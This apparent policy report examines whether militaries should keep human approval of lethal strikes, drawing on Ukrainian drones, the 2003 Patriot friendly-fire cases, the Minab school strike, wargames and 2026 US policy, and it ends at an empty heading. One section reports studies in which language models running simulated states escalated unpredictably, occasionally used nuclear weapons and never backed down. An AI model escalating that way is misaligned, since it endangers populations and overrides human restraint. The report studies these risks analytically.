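Nobody has published a count of how many Ukrainian strikes had a human choose the target, but accounts mostly agree that a human normally does. CSIS defines the Ukrainian term "last-mile navigation" as guidance that begins once an operator has confirmed the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in August 2026 that all systems now on the battlefield "largely" have a human in the loop. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* relays his remarks from Business Insider.

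There are several possible exceptions to "largely". In May 2025 a Ukrainian minister announced a "mothership" drone that carries two smaller attack drones up to 300 kilometres and, he said, can find and strike targets by itself. It was still being tested on the battlefield. Another Ukrainian company, ZIR, wants its drones to search an area for targets without any communication. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert described an operator guiding a drone to the target's area, where it searches for and identifies the target on its own. He also thought operators would remain necessary because a drone alone on a long flight might threaten friendly troops or civilians.

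Automation can also reduce the human's part in a decision without eliminating it. Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Already without an operator"), from October 2026, quotes someone saying that you may not even see the target while the AI sees it from a kilometre away and puts a square on it. A pilot who approves a square around something he can't make out formally meets a requirement for human deliberation without deliberating.

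### Why lost links matter more than reaction time

The V2U drone is slow enough for a human to approve its strikes. It cruises at about 60 kilometres an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, so it needs a minute to reach a truck a kilometre away. That gives an operator time to look at the picture and say yes or no, but jamming may keep the picture from arriving. The drone has only one satellite-navigation module, and the HUR thinks Russia has probably given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* reports.

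Ukrainian developers had the same motive. They had to cope with Russian jamming, interference from Ukraine's own jammers, and steep dives that can disconnect a drone from the Starlink satellite network.

Reaction time matters for moving targets. Bondar reports signal delays of two to three seconds between drone and pilot, in which a truck at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres, so a pilot steering by hand aims at where the truck was. Onboard software removes that delay, but it can take over the steering after a person has chosen the truck as the target.

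Whether jamming prevents a human from choosing the target depends on where the jammer is. Russian troops often protect a valuable vehicle with a small jammer that covers the surrounding 200 to 300 metres. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres a second locks on to the vehicle from a kilometre away. The pilot has 35 seconds to confirm the target before the drone comes within 300 metres and loses contact. If the software can't recognise the vehicle until the drone is 500 metres away, the pilot has ten seconds. In both cases a person can choose the target before software completes the flight.

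Jamming near the front line, or across a wide belt of territory, interferes with human approval much more, because the drone loses its link long before anyone has seen a target. This doesn't prevent human approval of a strike on a refinery, because someone chose the target beforehand. One operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks targets more than 1,000 kilometres away, receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission. Approval remains difficult for strikes on mobile launchers behind the jammed belt, because they can move after the mission is planned.

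Armies can also deal with jamming by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. No jammer can block the signal in the cable, so the pilot sees the target until impact. Both Russia and Ukraine expanded their use of these drones in 2024 and early 2025, while automatic guidance was proving unreliable. Russia gained an advantage over Ukraine by adopting this simple, fairly old technology, with a human in the loop throughout. The cable limits the drone's range, so it can't replace automatic guidance everywhere, but an army under heavy jamming can have good reasons to keep a pilot connected.

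### Each side cites the other

Ukraine and Russia study each other's drones and conclude that they must hurry. Russian engineers examined a damaged Bumblebee drone and wrote two technical intelligence reports, which noted the prototype's limitations but concluded that the technology would certainly prove effective and spread. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, said that Ukraine had to deploy AI drones quickly and widely or fall behind. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* describes an "existential" race to master swarms by 2027, although it also says that Ukraine's AI drones couldn't yet hit moving trucks.

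The United States and China are also responding to each other's strengths, though from a distance. American officials justified a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025 as an answer to China's larger numbers, according to BusinessWorld. Many of the PLA's requests were for technology to counter American strengths, particularly submarines and satellites. Probasco and her colleagues found that most Chinese requests were for small, quick projects, and urged American leaders to speed up their own buying. They also recommended talks with China about AI that supports military decisions.

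Rivals in such a race can easily misread each other. Ukrainian robots and drones captured a Russian position without infantry in April 2026. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* warns against treating "unmanned" as "autonomous", and notes that people steered the robots in a comparable attack in 2024. A Russian officer who missed that distinction might have concluded that Ukraine had handed the fighting over to AI. A Chinese analyst could similarly misread the Pentagon's new targeting manual, quoting its line about AI initiating actions as proof that Americans have no scruples, just as American officers quote Chinese writing on intelligentized warfare.

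The public record therefore shows that several adversaries are automating, but not that they are doing so faster, which the argument depends on. Russia may already let some drones choose their targets. But there is no good public evidence that China or Russia has generally removed people from decisions to attack, or that either is ahead of Ukraine in guiding drones automatically. Comparing China with the United States is harder still, since both keep their most advanced weapons secret.

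More spying could fill some of these gaps, for example by revealing a drone's software or a unit's standing orders. It couldn't fill all of them, because China's commanders may not know themselves whether they would let drones that had lost their communication links choose targets in the first week of a war over Taiwan.

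## What the faster side pays in errors, deception and escalation

The duel model leaves out the mistakes that human approval prevents. A state that drops this approval will make more of them, which will offset part of the advantage it gains from speed.

How much the faster side loses to errors depends on how many extra strikes it makes and how many of its strikes it wastes. Suppose a force with human approval makes 100 strikes a day and wastes five, so that 95 are useful. If it makes 110 without approval, it is worse off if it wastes more than 15 of them, or about 14%. If dropping approval doubled its strikes to 200, it would be worse off only if it wasted more than 105, or over half. Errors can therefore easily cancel a small gain in speed, though rarely a large one. These invented numbers treat a wrong strike as merely wasted, which understates the harm when a missile kills the force's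 own pilots.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the two operating modes of the Patriot air-defence system, which Hawley, a psychologist, had worked on for more than 35 years. A human is in the loop in the semi-automatic mode and on the loop in the automatic mode. The Army first used the automatic mode in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scud missiles, and returned with great confidence in it.

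On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs what went wrong:

1. The Patriot's computer matched the jet's descent to the profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria covered missiles from all over the world, not just the kinds Iraq had.
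2. The battery sent the jet an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, most likely because of a power failure that its crew couldn't see.
3. The battery could have tried a second, simpler code, but nobody had loaded it.
4. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.
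5. The crew had about a minute to decide, and launched. Both airmen died.

The board of inquiry listed among the causes the Patriot battery's "autonomous" operation, meaning that it was cut off from its headquarters. By the board's account, people decided to fire. They had learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within its rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

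Accounts of the second case conflict over whether anyone meant to fire. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that someone would check before anything fired. In Hawley's account, radar interference on 2 April produced a track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge at the battalion's control centre ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but because the system was in automatic mode, a launcher fired. The interceptor, launched at the false track, hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the official summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. They grew more confident as their reports agreed,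 and the centre ordered the launch.

American Patriot missile batteries fired in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and two of these (18%) hit friendly aircraft, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). In the other nine, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight successful interceptions of Iraqi missiles and one probable one. It reported that none of the nine missiles caused damage.

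Nearly one engagement in five hit a friendly aircraft, but only about one coalition flight in 20,500 was hit. The rates differ so much because coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired very few missiles at defended areas. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a tiny chance of mistaking an aircraft for a missile means that a large share of shots will be at friendly aircraft. The board concluded that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but fitted this war poorly, and it asked for more operator control.

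The strongest evidence that the errors did military harm is that the Air Force then barred the Patriots from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that, so in Hawley's judgment the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came. Two errors in automated operation thus caused a much longer delay than a careful crew would have needed, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

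The U.S. Army said it had changed hardware, software and tactics. Hawley adds that trainees now practise on cases like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. But he found that training was not much longer than before, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. He doubts that more monitoring would solve the problem. People do badly at jobs like the crew's, which Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's psychological study, described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley still favours near-autonomous operation against a saturation attack.

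### The school in Minab

The American strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 raises a different problem, since people approved the target and chose when to attack. The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry. Egypt Independent reports that Central Command received the findings in April and that officials then wanted to look further into failures that went back years. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame. Most details come from officials who spoke anonymously, many of them to Bloomberg in September.

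Their accounts agree that the basic cause was that American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays that walls and entrances had separated the school from the military area by about 2017, and that images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted structures. An analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that planners had little time before the war to prepare an overwhelming opening assault, and that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site.

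AI's role in the school strike remains disputed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that its sources blamed people. The Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reported that officials in the inquiry also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

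These accounts are compatible if the software worked as designed while its users skipped a check that they assumed it was making. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is also unclear. The Oman Observer article says Claude doesn't directly create targets, whereas The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested about 1,000 of them on the first day.

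Reported death tolls also differ. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media claimed that 168 children and 14 adults died. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The White House responded by criticizing the UN Human Rights Council's record.

The case doesn't show that a pause before approval would have saved the school. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. A commander who studied the old picture for another ten minutes would have approved the strike with more confidence. To catch the error, he needed a new image or the analyst's note. Software can help find such evidence. Palantir has since added a tool that re-examines the intelligence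 behind a target and has reportedly caught some anomalies.

It is also weak evidence that hasty targeting harms a state's war effort. The United States wasted two cruise missiles and brought serious legal and diplomatic trouble on itself, but no account suggests that Iran fought any better as a result. The case strongly supports opposing hasty targeting because it kills children, but the argument that haste loses wars needs other evidence.

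### Baiting a rule

An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. A weapon that chooses its own targets needs a rule for turning sensor readings into a decision, such as "attack anything that sounds like a ship's propeller". If the enemy learns the rule, he can make that sound where there is no ship or make his own ships quieter. This can work even if he doesn't understand the software, since he can try different sounds and watch what the weapon attacks.

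In September 1943 German submarines began to use a torpedo that steered towards propeller noise. Within weeks, Allied escorts were towing noisemakers to decoy it, although these slowed the ships and drowned out their sonar. A sailor steering the torpedo by sight would soon have noticed that it was chasing the wrong noise, but the torpedo had no way to detect the error.

Modern image recognition has a similar weakness. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a DARPA test in which engineers spent six days training a robot's detection software on Marines walking around. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot without being recognised as people, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. A human guard would have spotted most of them at once.

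More elaborate tricks can make software detect a particular object that isn't there. Anish Athalye and colleagues at MIT 3D-printed a toy turtle with a pattern computed to fool image classifiers, and a standard classifier labeled it a rifle in 82% of their photographs. They had full access to the classifier. An enemy normally wouldn't, but might get it from a captured drone.

These tests on a few prototypes show that deception is possible, but not how often it would work in a war against current systems. Engineers can also retrain software against a trick once they have seen it. The faster side is in danger because identical weapons share their mistakes. If each of 1,000 drones has an independent 2% chance of attacking the wrong target, about 20 will. If the enemy finds a decoy that reliably fools the software, all 1,000 may attack decoys before anyone can send an update. Jamming makes this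 worse, because a force that has lost contact with its drones can't correct them in flight or see what they are attacking.

People fall for decoys too. Ukrainian officials said in August 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, and there is no sign that those missiles selected their own targets. Human approval helps against decoys only when the approver has information the weapon lacks, such as that the "launcher" hasn't moved for a week. An officer who sees only one frame from the drone's own camera, with a square already drawn around the target, adds little protection.

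### Escalation in RAND's game

An accurate weapon can still harm its owner if it widens a fight its owner wanted to contain. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which RAND, an American research institute, tested this. Participants played China, the United States and its allies in a future East Asian crisis where both sides had autonomous systems. China left many decisions to machines but still had people on its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan kept decisions mostly with people and put more machines at the front.

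The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, summarises the game's moves. China followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When it also shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft, the allies sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

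RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In the Sasakawa summary, however, misunderstanding contributed more to the escalation than speed did. The American side couldn't interpret a move that a machine had recommended, and China may have thought that destroying uncrewed craft was a minor provocation. The fastest machines in the account, allied missile defences on fully autonomous settings, provoked no attack when China first saw them at an exercise. The side that kept people in charge made the deadly decision to sink the submarine.

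The game also gives some support to those who fear waiting, because the allied approach, which RAND judged less escalatory, left China to decide when to escalate. But this was one exploratory game in which players imagined weapons that didn't exist, so China's victory and the escalation are weak evidence of how often a real crisis would go that way.

In another tabletop game, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, experts considered safety protocols for keeping uncrewed craft from colliding with Chinese ones. Breaking Defense reported that they thought the United States and its allies should adopt the protocols even if China refused or cheated, because this would still reduce the risk of accidents and algorithm-driven escalation. A military gives up far less by avoiding collisions than by waiting for human approval to fire in battle, so their advice doesn't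 extend to every rule requiring that approval.

### Language models as generals

Since 2024 researchers have also let language models play the leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models, all long superseded, in charge of imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

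*Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a game with the opposite result. A team playing China faced two American security councils, one run by AI and one made up of people. China attacked the Taiwanese islands of Kinmen and Matsu after the AI council signalled that it wanted to avoid confrontation, but backed down against the human council, which seemed readier to fight. The AI council's restraint may have invited the attack, although the players representing China were American.

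Later work suggests that escalation depends heavily on which model is used. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at CSIS tested seven models in foreign-policy scenarios in 2025 and found some much more inclined to escalate than others. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which simulated nuclear crises between newer models, none ever chose to give way, even under acute pressure. League and Dawson (2026) staged a crisis between two nuclear-armed rivals with AI players to study what produces such behaviour, and concluded in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody knows yet.

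It could come from the model's training, the wording of the scenario, the list of permitted actions or the rules for scoring them. A model also has no cabinet to persuade, no cities to lose and no officers who might refuse an order. Researchers are still studying whether models make believable opponents, and the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a NATO–Russia game in the Arctic set up to test this. These experiments are a good reason not to let a language model run a crisis, but they have very little bearing on a drone that attacks tanks without waiting for approval, because the drone doesn't decide whether its country should go to war.

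### The flash crash of 2010

People who fear a "flash war" have in mind what happened to American markets on 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The two federal market regulators reconstructed the crash in a joint report:

1. A fund's program began to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. It set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and took no account of price.
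2. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts.
3. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. Many other firms' systems paused automatically as prices fell, which left fewer buyers.
5. The futures exchange's own safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to rise.

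Others dispute how much blame the fund deserves, but the feedback between programs is what matters for weapons. Each program followed a rule its owner thought reasonable, and together the rules produced a result no owner wanted. Two automated forces could do the same if each treated the other's defensive reaction as an attack.

The comparison between markets and war breaks down in several places. Trading programs can send thousands of orders a second almost for free, whereas a battery has a limited number of missiles and each one takes time to arrive. A pause helps in war, but in a market a trader who stops buying can make a fall worse. After the crash, exchanges cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone. Scharre also noted that no regulator can halt both sides in a war.

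The five-second stop is also an awkward precedent for supporters of human approval, because an automatic break ended the feedback without anyone deliberating. Weapons could have similar breaks, such as a limit on how many times they return fire before a person must confirm. That would protect against a runaway exchange with much less delay than requiring approval of every shot.

Human approval does not rule out a flash war either. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018) imagine one in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats machine speed as one of several dangers and argues that nuclear stability depends fundamentally on whether each side could still retaliate after being hit. A state confident that it could retaliate has less reason to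 act quickly, however fast its enemy's drones are.

### Whether people make fewer mistakes

These problems count against automation only if people would have done better, and often they don't. On 23 March 2003, the day after the Tornado was shot down, American A-10 aircraft fired on a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) reports that investigators blamed poor communications and a changed battle plan, among other things, and found that the pilots had acted appropriately on what they knew.

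The worst case is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but crew members, in the middle of a fight with Iranian boats, reported that it was descending towards them. The captain had to give the order to fire and had a few minutes to think, but the people around him had misread the system's data.

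Software doesn't panic or tire. If a weapon chose targets more accurately than a person could, human review would add delay without reducing errors, and might add errors by rejecting good targets. The argument from errors would then support automation. Collecting examples of disasters caused by people and by software can't settle which is more accurate, because disasters come to light while routine correct decisions leave no record.

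A fair comparison would give the same targets and sensor data to three groups: people alone, software alone, and software with a person who must approve each strike. It would count strikes on the wrong targets, valid targets missed, and the time each group took. It would also include tired crews, broken communications links, and an opposing team with weeks to study the software and invent decoys. Without that team, the trial would measure accuracy only against an enemy who makes no attempt to deceive.

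The trial would also have to be very large, because the worst errors are rare. The Patriots hit friendly aircraft once in 20,500 flights. To be 95% confident that a new air-defence system does so less often, testers would need about 61,500 flights without such an error, 1.5 times as many as the coalition flew in the whole invasion. Testers could simulate that many flights, but the simulation would include only situations that its programmers had anticipated.

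Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for lethal weapons. The Air Force's DASH experiments come closest. They tested software and human crews on the same planning problems, but with no live enemy trying to fool the software and no separate group to show what an approver adds. Armies may have better data that they keep secret. On the public evidence, errors do real harm, but how much is unknown, as is whether it outweighs the value of the time saved. The harm is most likely to outweigh that value where friends and civilians far outnumber enemies, as over Iraq in 2003, and least likely to in a mass missile attack, where almost everything on the radar is hostile and waiting is most dangerous.

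## Whether a state keeps the rule once it becomes costly

A government at war can't wait for a trial of 61,500 flights before it decides whether human approval is worth the delay. Its commanders want an answer now, and some will have seen a target escape while an officer was deciding. So it matters whether anything besides the government's own resolve makes it keep requiring that approval.

### What the law demands whatever the enemy does

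Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on protecting civilians from attack, requires a state to fulfil its duties to civilians even when its enemy violates the law of war. These duties expressly include taking precautions before an attack. The treaty also forbids attacks on civilians in reprisal. Britain accepted that ban but kept the right to retaliate for serious and deliberate attacks on its own civilians, after a warning and a decision at the highest level of government. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the treaty, although the United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

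The 1925 ban on gas was weaker in this respect because several states had reserved the right to retaliate. In any case, an enemy that only automates its attacks hasn't violated anything. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), no treaty bans fully autonomous weapons, and the Geneva conference of November 2026 gave governments two more years to draft proposals, which may be optional.

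The demands of the duty of precaution are less firm. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything "feasible" to verify that the target is military. Many governments take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. The duty sets no minimum time for the decision. An officer planning to bomb a bunker can feasibly spend a day on it, while an officer whose ship is 20 seconds from being hit cannot. The duty therefore still applies against a faster enemy, but a state has to do less to meet it.

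Some rules are not qualified by the word "feasible". However little time a commander has, he must not launch an attack if he expects it to cause harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military gain. It also matters who caused the time pressure. The enemy causes it when a launcher is about to fire, but when headquarters wants 500 targets by evening, the officer's own side causes it and could feasibly have given him longer.

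The treaties also don't require a person to approve each target. They make people responsible for distinguishing soldiers from civilians, but a commander can arguably meet that duty before launch by studying the area and limiting where and for how long the weapon may search. A deliberation requirement is stricter, so a government could drop it without breaking the law, provided that its commanders could still use the weapons in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians, which is only part of the requirement's purpose.

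### When defeat threatens

Some philosophers think that even the firmest moral limits give way if the alternative is catastrophe. Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, made the best-known case in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), using Churchill's term "supreme emergency". The danger must be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, much worse than an ordinary defeat. Walzer thought Britain met both conditions while it stood alone against Nazi Germany, so its leaders could order attacks on German cities that deliberately killed civilians. In his view, that justification ended once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and Britain was no longer close to losing, which was before most of the bombing took place. He also held that leaders who act in a supreme emergency still do wrong and bear the guilt for it.

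The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objects that the exemption favours states. If a state may kill innocent people to save its political community, he asks, why may a stateless group not do the same to save its own? He would rather have no exemption than one that so many people could claim. Brian Orend, another critic, treats such a case as a tragedy in which every option is wrong, though breaking the rule may be a government's only prudent choice. The British example also shows that a desperate state can break a moral limit and gain very little. An official study in August 1941 found that only about a third of the bomber crews who reported attacking their targets had come within five miles of them.

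Walzer's argument doesn't fit a deliberation requirement well, because it concerns whether a state may deliberately kill innocent people. A state that stops approving each target accepts a risk of more mistakes, which is less grave and might be justified by less than a supreme emergency. If the weapons made no more mistakes than officers do, the state would not seem to be breaking any moral limit, unless it is wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill. People who believe it is wrong in itself still have to decide whether their objection holds when the alternative is conquest by a genocidal enemy.

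Even a state that is losing has reason to drop human approval only if doing so would help. If it is losing because it is running out of interceptors or shells, it gains little by firing the last of them ten seconds sooner.

Walzer's test requires the danger to be imminent, but a government can't develop and test a new class of weapon in the week before it is overrun. If it wants the option of dropping human approval in an emergency, it has to build the weapons years earlier, when it would have no right to use them under that test.

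### Submarines and merchant ships

The most discouraging precedent is a rule that required submarine crews to stop and check before they sank a merchant ship. The naval powers wrote it into the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and restated it in a protocol of 1936. By the time war broke out, nearly 50 states had accepted the protocol, including Germany and Japan. Unless a merchant ship refused to stop or resisted a search, a submarine could not sink it before putting the passengers, the crew and the ship's papers in a place of safety, which usually did not include lifeboats on the open sea.

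Like a deliberation requirement, this rule slowed each engagement, and the delay put the submarine in danger. A submarine depends on hiding, but to follow the rule it had to surface, signal, wait, and perhaps send men across in a boat, while the merchant ship radioed its position or opened fire with a gun hidden on deck.

Germany began the war in 1939 by ordering its submarines to follow the rule. On the first day of war with Britain, a German captain broke his orders and sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than 100 people. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made stopping them more dangerous. Germany loosened its orders in steps over the following months. In May 1940 Britain announced that it would sink ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. By August 1940 Germany had declared that it would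 attack ships around Britain without warning.

The United States moved much faster. It had entered the First World War largely because German submarines were sinking ships without warning. Within about five hours of the start of the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the chief of naval operations, Admiral Harold Stark, ordered his forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". The order wasn't a reply to Japanese attacks on merchant ships. *"Execute against Japan"* (2009), by the naval officer and historian Joel Holwitt, shows that American naval planners had been preparing this change of policy for months.

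Attacking merchant ships without first checking them was effective. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost, and Japan, which imported its oil and much of its food, could not replace the ships. But the lack of checks also killed several thousand Allied prisoners of war, who drowned in the holds of unmarked Japanese ships that Allied submarines had torpedoed.

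After the war, the judges at Nuremberg held that the 1936 protocol was still law and that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarines, had violated it. But they cited the British order of 1940 and the American conduct in the Pacific as reasons not to base his sentence on those violations. The enemy's breaches did not end the legal duty, and were not supposed to, but they spared Dönitz punishment for violating it.

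A deliberation requirement is easier to keep than the submarine rule in that it seldom endangers the person who obeys it. An officer who takes two minutes to approve a strike on a depot is usually nowhere near the depot. The submarine rule was a military disadvantage in nearly every engagement it covered, while human approval is a disadvantage in some. Where it is a disadvantage, though, the submarine rule is a bad precedent. States abandoned that rule even though nearly every major power had accepted it, and a state that adopts a deliberation requirement alone can drop it without offending a treaty partner.

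### American policy in 2026

American officials insisted throughout 2026 that people make the decisions to use force, while changing much of what surrounds that practice.

In January Hegseth issued an AI strategy that urged the armed forces to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. He also required companies selling AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the order implied the department was reassessing its earlier restraints.

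Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the company declined to remove either limit. On weapons, it argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk," and the White House told all federal agencies to phase out its tools. Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026) reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked both measures in late March.

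Horowitz told Schneider that the company was probably right about the limits of language models, and that the Pentagon was neither using them in autonomous weapons nor talking about doing so. He saw the dispute as needless. It was more about who may set limits on the models' use than about any weapon the Pentagon wanted to field. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, raises the same question in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz. Nguyen thinks nobody has settled whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should answer it.

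A supplier's contract is a weak way to enforce a deliberation requirement. The customer can buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did, and a limit on one company's language model does not restrict a drone that runs on a simple image classifier. But the government could not waive the contract's limit by itself, and fought hard to remove it.

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June, giving the Pentagon 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09 and ordering annual reviews after that. The text published by the White House states as fact that adversaries won't wait. It describes America's competitors as using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but cites no evidence. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop could satisfy that requirement. The text doesn't mention human judgment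 over the use of force.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy. Horowitz found more continuity than change in the memorandum and had expected an update anyway, but said that everything depended on the update's substance. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in allied countries, and that those countries might then deny American forces their bases and airspace (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). The risk of losing that access gives the United States a selfish reason to keep people making decisions about the use of force, whatever its enemies do.

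The targeting manual approved in April, which Bloomberg revealed later in June, went furthest. It isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it. A new chapter on the future says that "our adversaries' own advances in AI", together with the speed of future warfare, "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The manual also warns against relying on AI without human oversight and says that decisions made with AI need "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't supply any, according to the report on NDTV.

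The phrase "may require" makes American restraint conditional on what adversaries do, although it is not an order. American planners could act on a mistaken belief about those adversaries as easily as on a correct one.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", although the Phalanx gun, which runs older software, selects and fires on targets by itself in automatic mode. A defense official told NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 affirms the human's place "in the loop", but the directive doesn't contain that phrase. Officials who believe this rule already exists may see little need to write it.

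### What the Senate wrote

Congress could give human judgment a firmer footing, because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself but needs a new act of Congress to change a statute. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defense bill. The draft repeats the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Arms Control Association lists what a weapon would need:

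- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to follow what it is doing
- a way to intervene or end the attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets

The bill would also make the directive's senior reviews a legal requirement, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The committee gave much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds.

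These provisions don't require deliberation. They would allow a weapon to pick its own targets while a person watches, ready to stop it. NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't spell out what human judgment would involve. That vagueness probably helped the bill win support from the Republican majority, which accepted a text that largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Requiring a person to approve every target would have lost some of those votes. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any such policy has to take account of what adversaries are doing, "because we're going to have to be able to respond".

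The bill then stalled in the Senate, where a motion to begin debate failed, 50 to 46. A week later, in July, the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in mid-November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and that both bills would lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress hadn't finished. Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the committee, so the text may fare better next year, although the president could still veto it.

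### Approval in name only

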